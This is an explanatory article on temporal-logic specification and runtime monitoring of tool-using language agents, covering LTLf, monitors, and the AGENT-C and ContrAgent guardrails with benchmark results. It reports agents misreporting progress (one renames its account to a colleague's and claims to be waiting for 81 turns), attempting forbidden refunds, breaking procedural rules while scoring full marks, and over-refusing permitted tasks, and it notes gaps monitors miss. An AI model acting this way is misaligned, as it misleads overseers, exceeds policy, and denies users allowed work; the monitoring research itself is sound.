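# Can temporal logic capture what we want from long-horizon language agents?

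## Temporal logic, agent logs and monitors

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order of events in time. It extends propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A short formula can then require an approval to come before a refund, or a reply to follow every request. Engineers have long used such formulas to check hardware, software and business processes. Researchers now apply them to language agents, which are large language models that carry out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next action.

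Many of the rules that companies want these agents to follow concern the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives two examples: a customer-service agent must not ship a product until the customer's payment has gone through, and a finance agent must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. Both rules are fairly easy to write in temporal logic, but an instruction to be honest with the customer is harder. Explaining why requires a log of what the agent did, a language for rules about logs, and a program that compares the log with the rule.

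### The record of a long task

"Long-horizon" is a property of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines it by how many sequential decisions or actions the task requires, whether or not the record of them fits in the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distrust any single step count because repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on tracking state and dependencies, or on recovering from errors, over repeated interactions. The model relies on surrounding software, the harness, to run the control loop, execute tool calls, store memory and handle retries. This also makes the harness the natural place to keep a log.

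In one run that Wang and colleagues analyse, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then clone it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, with 98 agent actions and 201 logged events. The failure was caused by the only two changes the agent made outside itself, which were renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person.

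An agent's trace is the ordered record of what it did and observed. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, writes the trace as an alternating sequence a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁ and so on, where each action is a tool call or a reply and each observation is a tool result or a user message. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), each agent action takes up one position, and the tool's result is included in the record of the call that produced it. This choice changes what "the next step" means. The Alex Turner run would have 98 positions if only actions count and 201 if every logged event does.

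### Propositions and labels

A formula refers to atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about one step, such as "a refund was issued", rather than to the raw text of a log. For example, a customer-service agent's log might show that the agent receives an approval, issues a refund, and then looks up another order. With the propositions *approve*, *refund*, *lookup* and *confirm*, the log becomes the sequence {*approve*}, {*refund*}, {*lookup*}. Each set contains the propositions that are true at that step, and *confirm* is not true at any of them.

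The labelling function produces those sets. Alamdari and colleagues define it as a function from the history of inputs and outputs so far to the set of propositions that now hold. It takes the whole history because a single message often gives only part of the evidence. Almost any procedure qualifies, including a pattern match, a unit test, a trained classifier, a human reviewer, or another language model. Xiao and colleagues use only deterministic tests, such as whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether the number of calls has passed a limit.

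Even *refund* can be defined in two ways. It could be true when the agent calls the refund tool, or only when the tool reports that the money has moved. Xiao and colleagues evaluate tests on a call before it executes and tests on a result once it arrives. A program meant to stop a bad refund has to test the call. No exact test exists for a proposition like "the agent greeted the customer warmly", so some labels will be wrong, and the verdicts computed from them can be wrong too.

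### The operators

Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on program correctness mostly concerned programs that take an input, compute and stop, so correctness meant producing the right output. That definition doesn't fit an operating system, which is supposed to keep running. Pnueli argued that the prevailing notions of correctness reduce to two concepts that also cover such programs. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality means that one situation is always followed sooner or later by another. His example of the second was an operating system that eventually grants every request it receives.

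His 1977 system had operators only for "always" and "eventually". He gave an example that needed more, a fairness rule that user B may not jump ahead of user A's earlier request for the same resource, but he treated only two "simple" cases, and this was not one of them. Manna and Pnueli's *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (1981) used "until" to add precedence properties of this kind. The language now called linear temporal logic, or LTL, has the operators below, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step.

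| Formula | Reading | Holds at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at step i or at some later step |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at step i and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ holds, or G φ holds |

(Many papers write a circle, a diamond and a box for X, F and G.)

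The approval rule, "No refund before approval", is written (¬refund) W approve, where ¬ means "not". It uses weak until (W) because ordinary until (U) also requires the approval to happen. Under (¬refund) U approve, a session in which the customer only asked about opening hours would count as a violation. The confirmation rule, "Every refund is eventually confirmed", is written G(refund → F confirm) and has the same form as Pnueli's request and response. The arrow means "if, then", so steps without a refund satisfy the condition automatically.

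Both formulas permit more than they appear to. F includes the present step, so a refund tool that confirms in the same step satisfies the confirmation rule. After a single *approve*, the approval rule no longer restricts refunds, so an agent that obtains one approval and then issues forty refunds does not violate it.

### Traces that end

Standard LTL assumes that a trace goes on for ever, which suits an operating system better than a customer-service session. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines LTLf, which applies the same formulas to traces with a last step. Most of the definitions carry over, but "every later step" now means every step up to the last.

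"Next" changes most visibly. X φ now requires that a next step exist, so it is false at the last step whatever φ is. Suppose the company wants a fresh approval for each refund. A natural attempt is to start the approval rule again after every refund:

(¬refund) W approve ∧ G(refund → X((¬refund) W approve))

This formula is false on the log *approve*, *refund*, end of session, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The refund was its last action, and X is false when there is no next step. Logicians therefore add a weak next operator, which is always true at the last step. Using it in place of X fixes the formula.

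Some familiar formulas lose their usual meaning over finite traces. Over infinite traces, G F p means that p happens infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that over finite traces it means only that p holds at the last step. So an instruction to keep checking the support queue, written as G F check, would accept a session in which the agent ignored the queue for 500 steps and checked it only at the last one. The confirmation rule keeps its meaning, because the arrow between G and F ties each confirmation to a refund. LTLf also cannot pick out exactly the traces with an even number of steps, although a regular expression (the pattern language of text search) can do so easily.

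### Safety and liveness

The approval rule and the confirmation rule fail in different ways. If the agent issues a refund with no approval on record, it has broken the approval rule, whatever it does afterwards. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "bad prefix" for an initial stretch of trace that violates a rule however the trace continues. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so the approval rule is one. A rule is a cosafety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, an initial stretch that satisfies the rule however the trace continues. "The agent eventually sends the report" is a cosafety property.

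The confirmation rule has no bad prefix. However many steps pass after a refund, a confirmation could still come at the next one. Rules that no unfinished trace can definitely violate are called liveness properties. De Giacomo and Vardi caution that the term fits finite traces poorly, because mathematicians usually reserve it for properties that no finite run can settle, while in LTLf every property is settled when the trace ends. The distinction still matters in practice, as the Alex Turner run shows. A ban on writing to the user directory is a safety property, and the agent violated it when it renamed the account. The requirement that the server eventually run is a liveness property, and it could still have been met throughout the 81 turns of waiting. A monitor that reports only definite violations would have reported nothing about that requirement until the run ended.

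### From a formula to a running check

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace as it unfolds and reports a rule's current status. The classic way to build one is to turn the rule's formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads each set of labels.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives an example with nearly the same form as the approval rule. A C++ program must not spawn a thread before initialisation finishes, which is written as (¬spawn) U init. The monitor for this property has three states. If we replace *spawn* with *refund* and *init* with *approve*, the monitor starts in an open state and stays there while neither event occurs. An *approve* moves it to a satisfied state, a *refund* without *approve* moves it to a violated state, and it never leaves either one. The monitor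 for weak until has the same three states. The two operators differ only if the session ends in the open state, which weak until accepts and ordinary until does not.

This machine also shows why monitors need an "undecided" verdict. With only two verdicts, a monitor in the open state would have to report either success, though a violation may still come, or failure, though none has occurred. Bauer and colleagues therefore have the monitor report true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. Their general construction builds one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, then finds the states from which each can still accept some continuation. It then makes both automata deterministic, runs them side by side and merges redundant states. The resulting monitor reports each violation or satisfaction at the first step where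 it is certain.

Such a monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, but it is seldom that large in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas taken from real-world specifications, and the monitors that could reach a verdict had about as many states as the formula was long. A more serious problem is that the monitors for the other 43 formulas had a single state that always reported "inconclusive", because only an infinite trace could satisfy or violate those formulas. The confirmation rule, read over infinite traces, has the same problem.

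Finite traces rescue it. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, and for the confirmation rule that automaton needs two states. In one no refund is outstanding, in the other at least one is. A *refund* without *confirm* moves the machine to the outstanding state and a *confirm* moves it back. The trace satisfies the rule if the session ends with nothing outstanding. (One confirmation clears every earlier refund, which may or may not be what the company had in mind.)

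For some formulas, a monitor can work without an automaton. Brunello and colleagues show that if a rule has the form "always, some statement about the past", the monitor can evaluate the formula directly on the trace so far, in time proportional to the trace length times the formula length. The approval rule can be written in that form, as "at every step, if there is a refund, there has been an approval". Exactly the same traces satisfy this version and the one with weak until.

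### Rewriting the rule after each step

Alamdari and colleagues prefer a method called progression, which keeps the formula and rewrites it after every step into whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy. A proposition turns into True if the current labels include it and False if they do not. X φ turns into φ. The other operators split into a part for now and a part for later, and writing prg for the rewriting, the ones needed here are:

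- prg(G φ) = prg(φ) ∧ G φ
- prg(F φ) = prg(φ) ∨ F φ
- prg(φ W ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ W ψ))

We can apply them to the log one step at a time. At step 1 *approve* holds, so the approval rule becomes True ∨ (…), which is True and stays True whatever follows. The confirmation rule is unchanged because there was no refund. At step 2 *refund* holds and *confirm* does not, so the part inside G becomes F confirm. The remaining formula is F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm), which means the agent must confirm this refund at some point and must also confirm any later ones. The lookup at step 3 leaves this formula unchanged.

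| After | Approval rule: remaining formula | Verdict | Confirmation rule: remaining formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *approve* | True | satisfied | G(refund → F confirm) | undecided |
| 2. *refund* | True | satisfied | F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm) | undecided |
| 3. *lookup* | True | satisfied | F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm) | undecided |
| session ends | True | satisfied | no step left for *confirm* | violated |

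"Undecided" covers two different situations here. After step 1 the agent has no outstanding obligation, so the trace would satisfy the confirmation rule if the session stopped there, but it would violate the rule if the session stopped after step 2. Xiao and colleagues split "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", which gives four verdicts in all. The finer verdict is useful for a task of several hundred steps because it amounts to a list of what the agent still has to do.

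Progression also leaves a readable formula, lets the operator add a rule mid-run without building a new automaton, and lets the harness put an outstanding obligation back into the agent's prompt. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that if it reports a violation, no continuation could have satisfied the rule. The proof assumes a perfect labelling function.

If we swap the first two entries, so that the log reads *refund*, *approve*, *lookup*, the approval rule becomes False at step 1 and the later approval cannot restore it. Because a specific action makes the violation certain, a monitor placed between the agent and its tools can block that action before it takes effect. Xiao and colleagues' system does this. They prove that blocking and after-the-fact review agree for safety properties, because a finished trace fails a rule exactly when some prefix of it already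 had (provided the trace meets any assumptions the rule makes about the environment). The confirmation rule fails when a required event never happens, so review can detect the violation but a monitor has no action to block.

The verdict on the confirmation rule also depends on where the log ends. If the agent's session closes at six and a separate process sends the confirmation overnight, the session's trace violates the rule even though the customer got the message. A deadline such as "confirm within ten further actions" helps because it gives the monitor a definite step at which to report a violation. But LTL measures time in steps rather than minutes, so a deadline in clock time needs a timed extension such as the one Bauer and colleagues develop.

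### Three questions to put to any rule

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, divides the problem into specification, verification and enforcement. Splitting specification in two helps show what temporal logic can capture, since a suitable formula may exist even if nobody can find it. That leaves three questions for any rule, whether it is used to block actions, audit old logs or train an agent through a reward machine, an automaton that issues rewards as it reads labelled events.

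The approval and confirmation rules can be written as formulas. LTLf cannot express a rule that depends on whether a count is odd or even, or a hyperproperty, which is a requirement that compares several runs. Even the approval rule needs more than a formula, because the proposition *approve* carries no order number. An approval for order 12 satisfies the rule for a refund on order 40 unless the labelling function matches the two. Some rules for agents depend on such matching throughout. *AgentLTL* (2026), for example, includes a check for trace grounding, which requires that everything named in the agent's answer appeared in some tool result.

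Checking the rule on a real run depends on the log containing the relevant facts, the labelling function finding them, and the verdict coming early enough to be useful.

Even a clear instruction in ordinary language can fit more than one formula. "No refund before approval" fits both the approval rule and the stricter version, which requires a fresh approval for each refund. The log *approve*, *refund*, *refund* satisfies the approval rule but violates the stricter one. A monitor will enforce whichever formula it is given, even if the company meant the other. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the bottleneck of the field. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. PDDL describes actions and goals rather than traces, so the figure does not carry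 over directly to LTL.

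## Checking identity before opening an order

τ-bench is a standard test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test uses tools to read and change the database of a simulated shop or airline. The shop's policy requires the agent to establish who the customer is before doing anything else, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. Without this rule, anyone who typed in an order number could read a stranger's order.

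*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a system that enforces such rules while the model generates its next tool call.

### A rule for any order

The formula (¬open) W identified, which has the same form as the approval rule, means that the agent opens no order until it has identified the customer. This is too weak, because it lets the agent identify one customer and then open another's order. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer called Sophia Hernandez gives her own email address and then asks to return a laptop from order #W7764382, which belongs to Ethan Thomas. An agent that looks her up and then opens his order satisfies the formula. An agent running under AgentSpec, a competing system, tried to do this.

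AGENT-C's rule also requires the identity to match the order. Without its separate checks that the lookup succeeded and that the order exists, it reads:

```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f))
```

Whenever the agent opens an order o, it must already have looked up a user by email, and the user ID that the lookup returned must be that of the order's owner. ("True" means that the rule applies to every such call, and ".*" matches any address.) In logical notation, where found(u) means that a lookup returned user u:

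∀t ∀o [ open(o) at step t → there is a step t′ < t with found(owner(o)) at t′ ]

This is a first-order temporal rule, because its variables range over data as well as time. Plain LTL has no equivalent of o. Its propositions are fixed in advance, so a shop would need a separate proposition for every order and every customer, and new ones each day. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling…* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses LTL with propositions that compare a field with a fixed value, such as a particular file path. That works for a benchmark, where the evaluators write the specifications for each task and know which files matter, but not for a shop that has to protect orders nobody has placed yet.

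A labelling function could do the matching instead, by marking each call that opens an order whose owner the agent has not looked up. The LTL formula would then only have to require that no marked call ever occurs. But the matching and the reference to the past would then be in the labelling code, where someone reading the formula can't see them. As a compromise, *MENTOR* (2026) keeps LTL but gives the propositions parameters, as in booked_train(x, y), and binds x and y to actual places at run time.

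### From a proposed call to a verdict

Another simulated customer, Aarav Anderson, wants to exchange two tea kettles in order #W4316152. The agent's model, the small open-weight Qwen3-8B, proposes get_order_details straight away. AGENT-C then does the following:

1. It parses the output into a tool name and arguments, and checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. It queries the tools' state, using read-only functions that the tool developers supply. One of these returns the order's owner. The trace doesn't contain that information yet, since the agent has not opened the order.
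3. It adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a formula true. If the formula is satisfiable, some continuation of the session could still obey the rules.
4. If it isn't, AGENT-C discards the call and samples another from the model. When the retries run out, it substitutes a call to a dummy tool that only returns an error message, which the model sees on its next turn.

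Anderson's case fails at step 3 because no lookup precedes the call, and nothing the agent does later can change that. In the next round, the model looked him up by name and zip code, then completed the exchange.

The solver applies the bad-prefix test from the previous section, extended to data. A call goes ahead only if the solver finds the formula satisfiable, so a timeout at the two-minute limit blocks the call.

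Step 4 depends on how much access AGENT-C has to the model. With an open-weight model, it controls generation token by token. It can delete a single argument of the wrong type and regenerate only that, or go back to the start of the tool name when the solver rejects the whole call. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with Claude or GPT models, AGENT-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and sends the entire prompt again if the check fails.

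Token-level control and reprompting block the same calls. When Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, conformance was 100% with both methods, but with reprompting the model completed fewer tasks (36.5% versus 42.1%) and generated more tokens per call (about 600 versus about 360).

### What the tests found

The evaluation used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task. Every agent, with or without a guardrail, had the policy in its prompt.

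Kamath and colleagues compared AGENT-C with two other guardrails, but only on the open-weight Qwen3 models. DynaGuard is a language model that checks the agent's output against a policy written in English. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility | Adversarial conformance (retail / airline) |
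|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 23.5 / 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AGENT-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 70.6 / 78.4 |
| GPT-5 | AGENT-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 70.6 / 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 | 66.7 / 90.2 |
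| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 | 98.0 / 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | AGENT-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 | 100 / 100 |

The paper's main result is that conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figures cover all 199 tasks, including adversarial ones that lower them. With ordinary retail customers, both models already followed the rules more than 90% of the time. With adversarial retail customers, Sonnet conformed in only 4 of 17 tasks. In one adversarial task, a customer demanded a refund to her PayPal account instead of the card she had paid with, and Sonnet tried to issue it even though its prompt prohibited this.

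The paper also reports that utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Those figures are five or six points higher than a weighted average of the paper's own benchmark results, but the table also shows gains of 1.5 to 4.8 points. Some gain is expected because utility counts a run that completes the task but breaks a rule as a failure. Blocking the bad call and letting the agent continue can turn that failure into a success.

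DynaGuard's utility was low for a different reason. In the Anderson case, it let the agent disclose the order before identifying him, then rejected many later calls. AgentSpec did much better, and beat AGENT-C on airline utility with Qwen3-32B. Its weakness is with rules that span several steps, such as the identity rule, which relates a lookup to a later call. According to Fu and colleagues' comparison of rule languages, AgentSpec directly supports conditions on one event or state, but not conditions that relate several events.

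Kamath and colleagues' comparison should be treated with caution because they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reran AgentSpec on newer models, using an updated τ-bench and its own set of rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, AgentSpec reached 86.0% conformance on airline tasks and 88.6% on retail, compared with 82.0% and 87.7% with no guardrail. *SOTERIA* was also testing a competing system, but its result is consistent with the earlier comparison.

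Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, and these may break the rules less often than the rows without a guardrail suggest. The 100% figures don't depend on the model in this way.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and AGENT-C allows another call, the trace still complies with that call added. Only a bug in the implementation could therefore have produced less than 100% conformance. The result reflects the enforcement software rather than the model's judgment, and it covers the rules exactly as the team wrote them.

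Those rules can differ from the policy. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The formula in the paper accepts a payment ID if it matches the original method or contains the text "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore satisfy the formula, though the refund tool might reject the card.

A second gap concerns customer consent. The policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent cancels or changes an order. Kamath and colleagues made this checkable by adding a tool, action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record that the customer agreed. The rule requires a matching call before the cancellation. An agent that recorded a "yes" without asking would still satisfy the rule, because the rule relies on the agent's own record.

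The identity rule checks only that somebody supplied the owner's email address. An acquaintance might know that address, so passing the check doesn't prove that the user is the owner. This weakness comes from the shop's policy, which the formula encodes accurately.

Other parts of the policy never become formulas over tool calls. For example, the agent must not make up information or give subjective recommendations, but it could do either in an ordinary message without calling a tool. He and colleagues state this limit explicitly for their own system. They check clause by clause that they have a formula for every rule that governs database changes and that a monitor could enforce from the tool calls.

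### What a monitor can enforce

The identity rule suits AGENT-C because it is a safety property. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a single run and can only halt it, without information about what the program would do next. Suppose a run currently breaks a policy but could repair the violation later. The monitor can't wait for the repair, because the run might end first. But halting the run also prevents the repaired version, which the policy allows. Such a monitor can therefore enforce a policy exactly only if no later step can repair a violation, which makes the policy a safety property.

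In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller may stop. The confirmation rule for refunds has the same problem.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property because each violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) states the general condition that a policy is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can block, rather than one it can only observe. A monitor can block an agent's tool calls, but not the passage of time, the customer's messages or changes that other staff make to the database. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process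 alters the tools' state. If a warehouse worker ships an order just after AGENT-C has read its status as "pending", the agent's cancellation could go through based on the outdated status.

AGENT-C lets the model try again instead of only halting. Schneider concluded that letting a program replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, but with a retry the agent can still finish the task, as it did for Anderson.

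Monitors can enforce more properties if they can hold back actions or insert their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as "edit automata". For the confirmation rule, the monitor would intercept the refund, return a fake success message to the agent, and wait. If the agent sends the confirmation, the monitor carries out both actions. If the session ends first, the refund never happens and the rule holds. When every run is finite, edit automata can enforce any property that a program can decide and that an empty run satisfies. This includes the confirmation rule but not "eventually send the report", which an empty run violates.

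The result assumes unlimited memory for held actions. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that finite automata can recognise. The result also assumes that the monitor can fake any action, and Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. If the program needs the reply before it can continue, the monitor has to send the message for real and can't take it back. Opening an order is similar, because the agent needs the contents to decide what to do next. Insertion is also limited, because a monitor could send a standard confirmation on the agent's behalf but couldn't send a report that the agent never wrote.

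AGENT-C's language includes an "after" rule, which a developer can use to write the confirmation rule. AGENT-C doesn't hold calls back or insert missing ones. When the model stops calling tools, the solver checks whether any call required by an "after" rule is still missing. If one is, AGENT-C ends the session with an error status. The proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without that status.

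## Following an operating procedure to the end

A company's operating procedure usually combines many rules like the identity check. A bank's transfer procedure might fix the order of the checks, cap the amount, limit the number of attempts and require the bank to notify the customer afterwards. An agent can leave such a procedure unfinished even if every call it makes is permitted. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, represents a procedure as a library of small contracts, each with its own monitor.

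### Contracts, predicates and counters

A contract consists of two LTLf formulas. The assumption describes what the environment must supply, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A session satisfies the contract if "assumption → guarantee" holds, so the agent doesn't violate the contract if the policy service sends bad data.

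A trigger such as "if the customer asks for a refund" belongs inside the guarantee, because it creates a duty during the session. An assumption determines whether the agent is answerable for the guarantee at all. Keeping the two apart lets an operator see whether the agent or its environment failed. In both contracts that the paper works through step by step, though, the assumption is "true", so the agent is always answerable for the guarantee.

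The propositions are deterministic tests, which the paper calls interaction predicates. Some are simple, such as Call(refund). OutHas checks a tool's result for a pattern, and Said checks the model's output for one. Other predicates compare numbers, such as Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 for a single argument or Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2 for a running count.

Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. The agent gets approval, then proposes a $50 refund. Call(refund) is true and the amount test is false, so no continuation can satisfy the guarantee. ContrAgent rejects the call, removes it from the monitored trace, and tells the model which contract the call would have broken and, when possible, what to do instead.

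Plain LTLf can express "at most two transfers", but the formula grows with the limit. ContrAgent keeps the count outside the automaton and passes in only whether it is within the limit, so the automaton for G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 200) is no bigger than the one for G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2). The labelling function has to do more, as with order ownership, but here the count at least appears in the formula. The counts are correct only if the harness reports every event, which Xiao and colleagues assume.

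### Duties that stay open

After an unconfirmed refund, ContrAgent keeps the contract for the confirmation rule, G(refund → F confirm), in a state called ACTIVE, which means only that the rule has not been permanently violated. The agent can carry on with other work for hundreds of steps. At the end of the session, ContrAgent sends the model a message about each open duty, asking it to perform the missing action. If the agent doesn't, the contract changes to FAIL. AGENT-C gives such a session an error status, so the main practical difference between the two systems is ContrAgent's reminder.

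A developer can get more control by requiring the confirmation immediately after the refund, with G(refund → X confirm). ContrAgent then tells the agent to confirm next and rejects any other action it proposes. This version also prevents one confirmation from counting for several refunds. But the agent can no longer look up the customer's email address between the refund and the confirmation. It can still stop right after the refund, and then the contract fails.

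### Enforcing whole procedures on SOPBench

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from standard operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, including a bank, a hotel and a university. Each procedure is written as a program. The agent gets a plain-language description of the procedure, and the program checks whether the agent complied. Several strong models of the time passed only 30% to 50% of the cases.

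Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks from each domain. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it or its guard correctly stopped. Xiao and Liu, two of the three authors, have a stake in the results. They list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source monitoring software.

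| Condition | Mean success (%) | Mean safety (%) | Success / safety with 10 or more constraints (%) | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure, no guard | 91 | 32 | 100 / 0 | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 | 18 / 84 | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 | 6 / 96 | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 | 100 / 100 | 0.135 s |

The agent in the first row hadn't been told about the procedure, so its 32% is weak evidence of disobedience. The second row is a more useful comparison. Putting the procedure in the prompt brought safety to 94%, but the agent then refused many tasks that the procedure allowed, and it refused more as the procedures got longer. ContrAgent's advantage over prompting is therefore mostly in success. The agent under ContrAgent didn't have the procedure in its prompt and learned about each rule only when it encountered it.

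Xiao and colleagues attribute ContrAgent's shortfalls to the agent or the scoring. In healthcare, success dropped from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes didn't try again after a rejection, even though it was allowed to. In the university domain, safety was only 83% because the benchmark's outcome-based scoring couldn't distinguish permitted changes the agent made from forbidden ones.

The gap between the methods widened with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With the procedure in the prompt, safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate fell from 90% to 68%, since a monitor that blocks bad calls doesn't make the model any better at finishing the task.

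These results assume that the right formulas already exist. Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the benchmark's tree of constraints, and the benchmark grades agents using code for the same procedures. A company would usually start from a written policy, which ContrAgent can translate with a language model and human review. Formalising the policies took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, but while auditing their results they had to correct encoding errors and add rules they had missed.

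ContrAgent's contracts have gaps too. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts flagged fewer than 1% of compliant runs for 19 of the models. But they caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, and 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correcting the most influential label raised the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the misses to violations that no contract covers. These misses are hard to reconcile with 98% safety in the live test. One possible explanation is that SOPBench normally gives agents the procedure, so the violations in recorded runs may be the subtler ones that agents still commit after reading the rules.

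### Right outcome, broken rules

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds a telecom company to the shop and the airline. It scores a run mainly by whether the database ends up in the correct state. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a run in which a customer had seven flight reservations, some of them booked by mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled the right two and received full marks. Along the way it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message four times, which the airline's policy forbids. Of 58 Claude runs with full marks, 48 broke at least one procedural rule, according to a language model that judged them.

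Xiao and colleagues repeated the exercise with contracts in place of a judge. They replayed 4,464 recorded runs, with four attempts at each task. The first number in each cell below is how often all four attempts reached the correct outcome, and the second is how often all four did so without breaking a rule.

| Model | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 → 0 | 36.0 → 0 | 25.4 → 0 |
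| Claude 3.7, ignoring the rule on text with tool calls | 59.6 → 59 | 36.0 → 26 | 25.4 → 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 → 46.5 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 19.3 → 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 14.0 | 17.5 → 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 → 41.2 | 38.0 → 30.0 | 26.3 → 12.3 |

Claude's zeros come almost entirely from the rule against combining a tool call and text for the customer in one turn, which between 97% and 99% of its successful runs broke. Without that rule, Claude loses almost nothing in retail and has the best retail score of the four models. It still loses ten points in airline and about six in telecom because it breaks other rules too, but the effect is much smaller than the zeros suggest.

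The rule against combining text with a tool call is trivial to formalise as G ¬(text ∧ call) if each turn takes up one position in the trace. But LTLf can't express how much a violation matters. Sharma and colleagues counted 449 instances of text with a tool call in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs and none in o4-mini's. They also found seven cases in which o4-mini changed an account without the required authentication, and none for Claude. Most companies would care far more about the seven unauthenticated changes. A score that treats any violation as failure can't reflect that unless someone assigns weights to the rules.

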